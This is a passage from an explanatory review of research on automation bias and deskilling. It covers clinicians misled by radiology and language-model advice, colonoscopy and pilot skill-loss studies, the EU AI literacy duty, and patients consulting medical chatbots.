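
The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Dratsch said it was surprising that the system had misled even them.

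When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that checked only its radiologists' overall accuracy with a good AI system might therefore not notice which of them could manage without it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table does not show how much worse they did with bad advice than they would have done alone. Some of the difference it shows between good and bad advice is the benefit of good advice.

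Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so part of the effect may have little to do with AI.

Experience protected readers better from software errors in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the software. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study cannot establish that experts are immune.

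### When the software marks nothing

The stroke letter was mainly about doctors who take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this in breast screening, with a commercial product instead of a simulated one. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with software that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% unaided and 39% with the software.

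The set also included 14 normal mammograms on which the software raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the software and 21% without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of AI's alarms, but scepticism alone would not make them more accurate than they were unaided. The software's scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so when they could see the software's marks, which had scores between 10 and 35.

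Alternatively, the readers may have been less inclined to recall women in the second round, which would lower their sensitivity and raise the share of normal mammograms they cleared. Everyone read unaided first, so the effect of the software is hard to separate from the effect of the order.

An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the software had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that the readers searched less thoroughly with the software. That may be true, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

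### Wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can check a mark that software puts on a mammogram by looking at the same spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis and supporting argument can take almost as much work as making the diagnosis.

Early research suggested that doctors made too little use of these models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation.

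*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians' over-reliance on AI advice, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

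Physicians who received only the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. The difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for the share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had bad advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants did so.

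The training evidently did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Another trial in Pakistan found much better results among the same kind of doctor. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of LUMS, a university in Lahore, studied physicians trained to use language models, giving some access to a model and others only conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. Even the physicians who got flawed advice in the other trial scored higher than the group without the model in this one. The doctors and cases may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but it would be a mistake to conclude that doctors should avoid any model that sometimes gives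 bad advice.

Sánchez, whose literature search ended in August 2026, concludes that AI helps doctors with detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. That conclusion relies only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the LUMS result is strong evidence against it.

Nearly all of these trials used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In a written case, somebody has already asked the patient the right questions. A doctor who meets the patient has more chances to notice that the model is wrong, but also to give it incomplete information.

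### How AI can mislead doctors and still help overall

The best evidence that radiologists do better with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do, according to Sánchez.

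The MASAI trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, to check whether radiologists who found more cancers with AI were also missing more of the dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, just within the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

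Routine screening programmes have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI.

These results are compatible with automation bias because most of the advice in a good screening programme is right. To see how the effects combine, suppose the software flags 900 of 1,000 women with cancer and misses 100.

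| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the software flags | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| 100 cancers the software misses | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 780 | 840 |

The radiologists miss half of the cancers they would have found among the unflagged 100, but they still find 60 more cancers in total.

Whether the software raises readers' overall sensitivity depends on how often it misses cancers. Let *m* be the share of cancers it misses, *g* the readers' gain in sensitivity on the cancers it flags, and *h* their loss on the ones it misses. Overall sensitivity rises when (1 − *m*) × *g* is greater than *m* × *h*, which happens when *m* is below *g* / (*g* + *h*). With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 30, the software must miss fewer than 25% of cancers to help overall.

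In the test set that Taib and colleagues used, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. At that rate, the radiologists in the example would find 40 fewer cancers per 1,000 with AI than without it. Researchers have good reason to fill a test set with the software's errors, because they would otherwise need thousands of mammograms to find enough of them to study. But results from such a set cannot show whether a screening programme should use the software. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 experiment with 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI.

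Some products in routine use have missed far more than 25%. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, according to Sánchez. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not easily discover this.

Some patients also lose out even when the total improves. In the example, AI helps find 90 cancers that radiologists alone would have missed, but it also causes 30 to be missed that they would have found. The women with those 30 missed cancers are mostly not among those who benefit, and usually nobody can tell who they are.

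### Reading first, and other remedies

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises doctors to form their own opinion before they open the AI's output. Pesapane says this is the protection that takes the least effort against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the timing of an AI's analysis affected how well 70 American doctors answered written cases. One group saw the analysis of each case, from a customised version of GPT-4, before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did better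 by 8.9 points.

The trial shows that doctors do worse by reading first when the AI is better than they are. It is not good evidence against reading first in general, because the AI alone scored nearly 90%, and doctors who defer to advice that good will do well. A proper test would give doctors deliberately wrong advice in both orders and compare how many followed it.

It also shows that doctors who read first still make some bad revisions. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors in the second group improved their scores on the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output, some trainees changed a mammogram's category because the software pointed out something they had missed, and others because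 they trusted the software more than themselves.

The AI can also anchor on the doctor. Everett and colleagues found that when doctors entered their answers first, the AI's list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, even though the researchers had told it to disregard those answers. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A safer design would have the AI write its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and show it only after the doctor has finished.

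Breast screening can keep the radiologists' opinions more separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so a missing flag could not make them search less carefully. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. But this still requires two radiologists for every mammogram, so it loses most of the time saved in MASAI. It would not suit stroke triage, where an alert has to arrive before anyone reads the scan.

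Another approach is to tell doctors when to doubt the software's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

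That is a useful gain, but the errors in the test may have been easy to catch, because the researchers had inserted them and other models could probably recognise many of them. When a model makes its own mistake, the others may well make the same one, and the traffic light would show green. Physicians who have learned to rely on the colour would then have less reason to check.

Showing doctors the reasons for an AI's output is not a reliable remedy either, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

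AuntMinnie reports that the NHS researchers advise software makers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. This makes sense for readers with 14 years' experience, but the inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer. The NHS readers also took longer when the software made more marks, needing a median of 25 seconds for a mammogram with none and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

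Making doctors more suspicious of AI can lead them to underuse it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. The physicians who had access to GPT-4 but scored 16 points below it may have lost more by ignoring good advice than they would have by following bad advice.

Changes to the screen will not reveal that the software has become worse, for instance after an update to the mammography machine. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. Such tests do not depend on individual doctors noticing a rare error, and a hospital could use the results to judge whether the software's miss rate is still low enough to justify using it.

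### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis in almost all of these arrangements. Sánchez points out that they may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one.

Such disputes have begun to reach the authorities in Britain. In September 2026 Daniel Sokol, whose opinion article Sánchez cites, reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. He also reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have a better reason for accepting one than that the software produced it. Pesapane asks radiologists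 to note every disagreement with the software, so that after a year they would be able to see where it fails in their own department.

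## Whether operators lose skill: colonoscopy and manual flying

Doctors who use diagnostic software sometimes have to work without it, for example when a cyberattack takes a hospital's computers offline. If Bainbridge was right that operators lose skills they rarely practise, these doctors may then do worse than they did before they had the software. The best-known medical evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, but studies in Japan and Norway found no such loss. Research on airline pilots goes back much further and suggests that people keep their manual skills better than their ability to work out what is going on.

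### The Polish study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination.

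The four Polish centres introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The comparison left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

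| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

How much this mattered to patients is less clear. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). The additional missed growths may therefore have been mostly small, although advanced adenomas are rare enough that a change could easily have gone undetected.

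### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres that did without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards.

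In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because the heavier workload left them tired or hurried. The workload may have grown less than these figures imply, because they cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and screening colonoscopies had stopped. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, so they could not check whether anyone was rushing.

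Patients in the second period also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. The adjustment was incomplete because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Sánchez adds that the season may have affected the result.

The detection rate with AI on also raises a doubt about the deskilling explanation. It was lower than the rate before AI arrived, even though an earlier trial had found that this product raised detection by about 20%. If something unrelated to AI had reduced detection to 22.4% on all days, the software's usual benefit would have brought the rate to about 27% on the days it was on, not far from the 25.3% that the researchers found. The figures also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues prefer, in which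 AI made the doctors worse and then made up for part of the loss. If they are right, randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their control groups were also using it on other days.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to rule out other trends, but it is equally a reason to doubt that AI eroded those skills. They suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, which sounds more like complacency. A doctor could presumably start looking carefully again the next day, but would have to relearn a lost skill.

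In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors reallocate their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel. That could improve the examination while the software is on, but when it is off, nobody takes over the job of spotting growths. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

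### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the doctors for three years and analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. The doctors did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI, and those who were already good at it before the hospital introduced the software seem to have improved.

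An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal but noted that the study covered one hospital and that its authors included developers of the software. Doctors could also have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial also says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included none.

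Two British doctors, Henry and East, point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that, in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the software was unlikely to have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way. Okumura's explanation seems more plausible than doctors missing a 2 cm tumour because the software distracted them, but only a randomised comparison could settle the question.

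The Norwegian study is the closest to a direct test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

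| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. The confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% but not one of up to 24%. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret, because they did their last set of colonoscopies about 17 months after their first, by which time they should have improved anyway, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in that last set.

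Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect may have been stronger, and it may wear off once doctors stop using the software. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not get worse. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor is perhaps most likely to miss.

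These results make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced doctors, but a temporary loss of attention remains possible. A better test would compare centres that get AI with similar centres that don't, and measure unassisted performance in both. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that included a comparison group without AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. However, the study did not measure how doctors performed without the devices afterwards.

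### What airline pilots forget

Long before cockpits had much automation, researchers were measuring how quickly pilots forget. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The trainees had retained their handling of the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

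Airline pilots fly all the time but get little practice at the tasks that automation does for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to test 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. The pilots first followed a programmed route with varying amounts of help from an autopilot, which flies the aircraft, and a flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make. Only two said they ever practised with both switched off, but most of the 16 still flew well that way.

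The pilots had more trouble when they had to do the thinking as well. None of them had recently practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. When they had to, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. In the earlier test, when they flew the arrival by hand but the computer still navigated, they strayed on 5 of 48, by an average of about 730 feet. The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument, and the pilots often struggled to recognise the faults without them.

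About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at the cognitive tasks. This suggests that supervising automation can maintain a skill if the pilot follows what the automation is doing, although less capable pilots may simply be more prone to daydreaming.

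The study shares a weakness with the Polish one, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began relying on automation. Casner and colleagues inferred a loss from the pilots' reports that they had once had plenty of training in these skills.

After an abandoned landing, pilots missed their target speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but on only 2 of 32 when they flew without the flight director. The researchers had also noticed missed speeds earlier in the flight, and suspected that the cause was the automatic throttle or pilots' understanding of how it behaves without the autopilot. Forgetting had little to do with this result, so more practice at flying without automation would not help.

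### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. All 228 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The captain had put two copilots at the controls and left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

The French investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012) describes the sequence. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the aircraft no longer prevents the pilot from stalling it. The copilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they never recognised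 the stall, although the stall warning once sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

BEA's findings on the crash point more clearly to missing training than to skills eroded by automation. Neither copilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently, or in using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Years of flying on autopilot may also have weakened their basic handling, but there was no earlier test of it to compare with.

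### Three problems that look like lost skill

It helps to separate three problems, since each needs a different remedy.

Some people, like the copilots of flight 447, never learned the skill. AI can cause this by doing the work for people who are supposed to be learning it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, and those without averaged 67%. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. That study had only six doctors, but it suggests that people may learn more from a tool that points at a polyp than from one that writes the answer for them.

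Other people learned the skill and lost it through disuse. Lenharo describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when they no longer had it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Disuse probably also explains the pilots' trouble with radio navigation.

The last problem is too little practice at recognising when the system is wrong. Someone can do the task well by hand and still not realise when they need to take over. The pilots who struggled to identify faulty instruments had this problem, and perhaps so did the copilots who did not act on the stall warning. Of these problems, this one is the most relevant to AI that usually works, because ordinary use provides few examples of failure.

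### Practice and training

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work or simulation with AI switched off, and want hospitals to record doctors' performance with and without it as separate figures. Keeping separate figures would cost little and would at least show a hospital whether its doctors were losing skill. Each day of treating patients without AI would probably mean some missed growths, since doctors in the Polish centres found an adenoma in about three more patients per hundred when it was on. Simulation avoids this, but nobody has shown that either kind of practice preserves doctors' skills.

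Aviation has more experience with compulsory practice. Under American rules, pilots may not fly by instruments alone after six months of inactivity, while a pilot who flies by sight without passengers can go almost two years without flying. Casner and colleagues trace this difference to early research on forgetting. Their results suggest that airlines should be careful about what pilots practise. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but they left the flight director on, so they were mainly practising the manual skills that last anyway.

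Training with seeded errors, in which an instructor deliberately makes the system fail, gives operators practice in recognising failures. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and does not show how long the benefit lasts. Colonoscopy instructors could use this method without risk to patients by showing recorded videos in which the software misses some growths.

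### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide AI systems, and deployers that use them, to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, weakened this to a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as a binding obligation of means. The EU's member states had wanted to make the duty purely voluntary.

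According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty covers employees and others who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf, and the measures should take account of what those people already know. Organisations do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). This change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier duty required only best efforts.

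A hospital could probably comply with Article 4 by giving its doctors a course on how the software works and where it fails. That would help doctors who have never learned about the system, but the Pakistani physicians who followed ChatGPT's wrong advice had 20 hours of such training beforehand. A doctor can also know that the software sometimes misses polyps and still be unable to find them without it. Nothing in these summaries of Article 4 suggests that a hospital must have its doctors practice with the AI switched off, or measure how well they do without it.

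## Patients who consult chatbots

The EU's AI literacy duty does not cover someone at home who asks a chatbot about a headache. Patients get no training in using chatbots, and few know enough medicine to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The best evidence on what patients learn from chatbots is a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In it, language models working alone could name a relevant medical condition almost every time, but people using the same models did so about a third of the time at most. These people also did worse than those who used a search engine or whatever else they normally relied on.

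### The Oxford study

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to work through. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The others ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants scored a point if they named at least one condition on the list.

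The researchers randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
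| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the correct course of action. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

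The gap between the models and their users is probably smaller than it looks. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who named 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people filling in the same form. Patients' safety also depends more on what they do than on whether they can name the illness, and on that measure the chatbots neither helped nor harmed them.

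### Where the information got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario and in 69% of conversations with users. Users named a relevant condition in their final answers in less than 34.5% of cases. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversations, and by at least another 34 from the conversations to the users' final answers.

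To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not.

The models also made poor use of what users had told them. In two conversations, the model focused its answer on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two others, it started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. One user in Britain got part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

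Users often failed to pick out the right condition even when the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so a user who picked one of the model's suggestions at random would have done almost as well.

Some users asked leading questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the reply. Two seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Other users noticed when the model went wrong and redirected it.

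### Which errors were the users'

Leaving out an important symptom is a human error, because the task required the user to report it. In Reason's terms it is usually a mistake, since the user does not know that the symptom matters. But doctors expect patients to leave things out, so they ask questions. A chatbot that gives a diagnosis without asking any is poorly designed for the job, so the omission is also a fault in the product.

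The contradictory advice about the brain haemorrhage was the models' fault alone. Each user saw only one answer and could not know that someone with the same symptoms had got the opposite one. The wrong phone numbers and the digression about Saudi Arabia were also the models' fault, though a careful user could have noticed them.

Blame is harder to assign when the model named the right condition and the user left it out. The user made the omission, but the models had left the person with the least medical knowledge to choose between several possible diagnoses, the part of the task that most requires it. A better answer would have explained which condition was most likely, which was most dangerous, and what the user should do now.

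One user held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later. This deprived the model of useful information, but it was a sensible thing to try for someone who had few other ways to verify the output.

### Whether newer models do better

All three models are now several generations old. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model tested in the study, and a spokesperson said its current models are significantly better at answering health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to make common types of mistakes, including in urgent situations.

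That is plausible, but it may not help much with the problem that Bean and colleagues found. Their models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so more medical knowledge could improve that figure very little. It could do more to improve the models' advice on the course of action. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

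Researchers have continued to test newer models without patients. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases. Such tests cannot show what a patient would have left out or misunderstood.

Using another language model to play the patient does not solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than the human participants. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than people did, so a company that relied on them could easily miss the problem.

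### Chatbots that ask questions first

A more promising change is to have the chatbot interview the patient. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots normally do. The other four drew out more information with follow-up questions.

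The researchers counted a version as correct if any of its top five diagnoses matched the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. The four versions that interviewed the user were right in roughly 72% to 78% of cases and were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot followed the standard questions that medical students learn or chose its own.

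This is good evidence that follow-up questions help, because the participants had real symptoms and the researchers assigned the versions at random. However, only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly. Most of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled never completed a conversation. If long interviews led people who describe their symptoms badly to quit, the versions that asked more questions would look better than they are.

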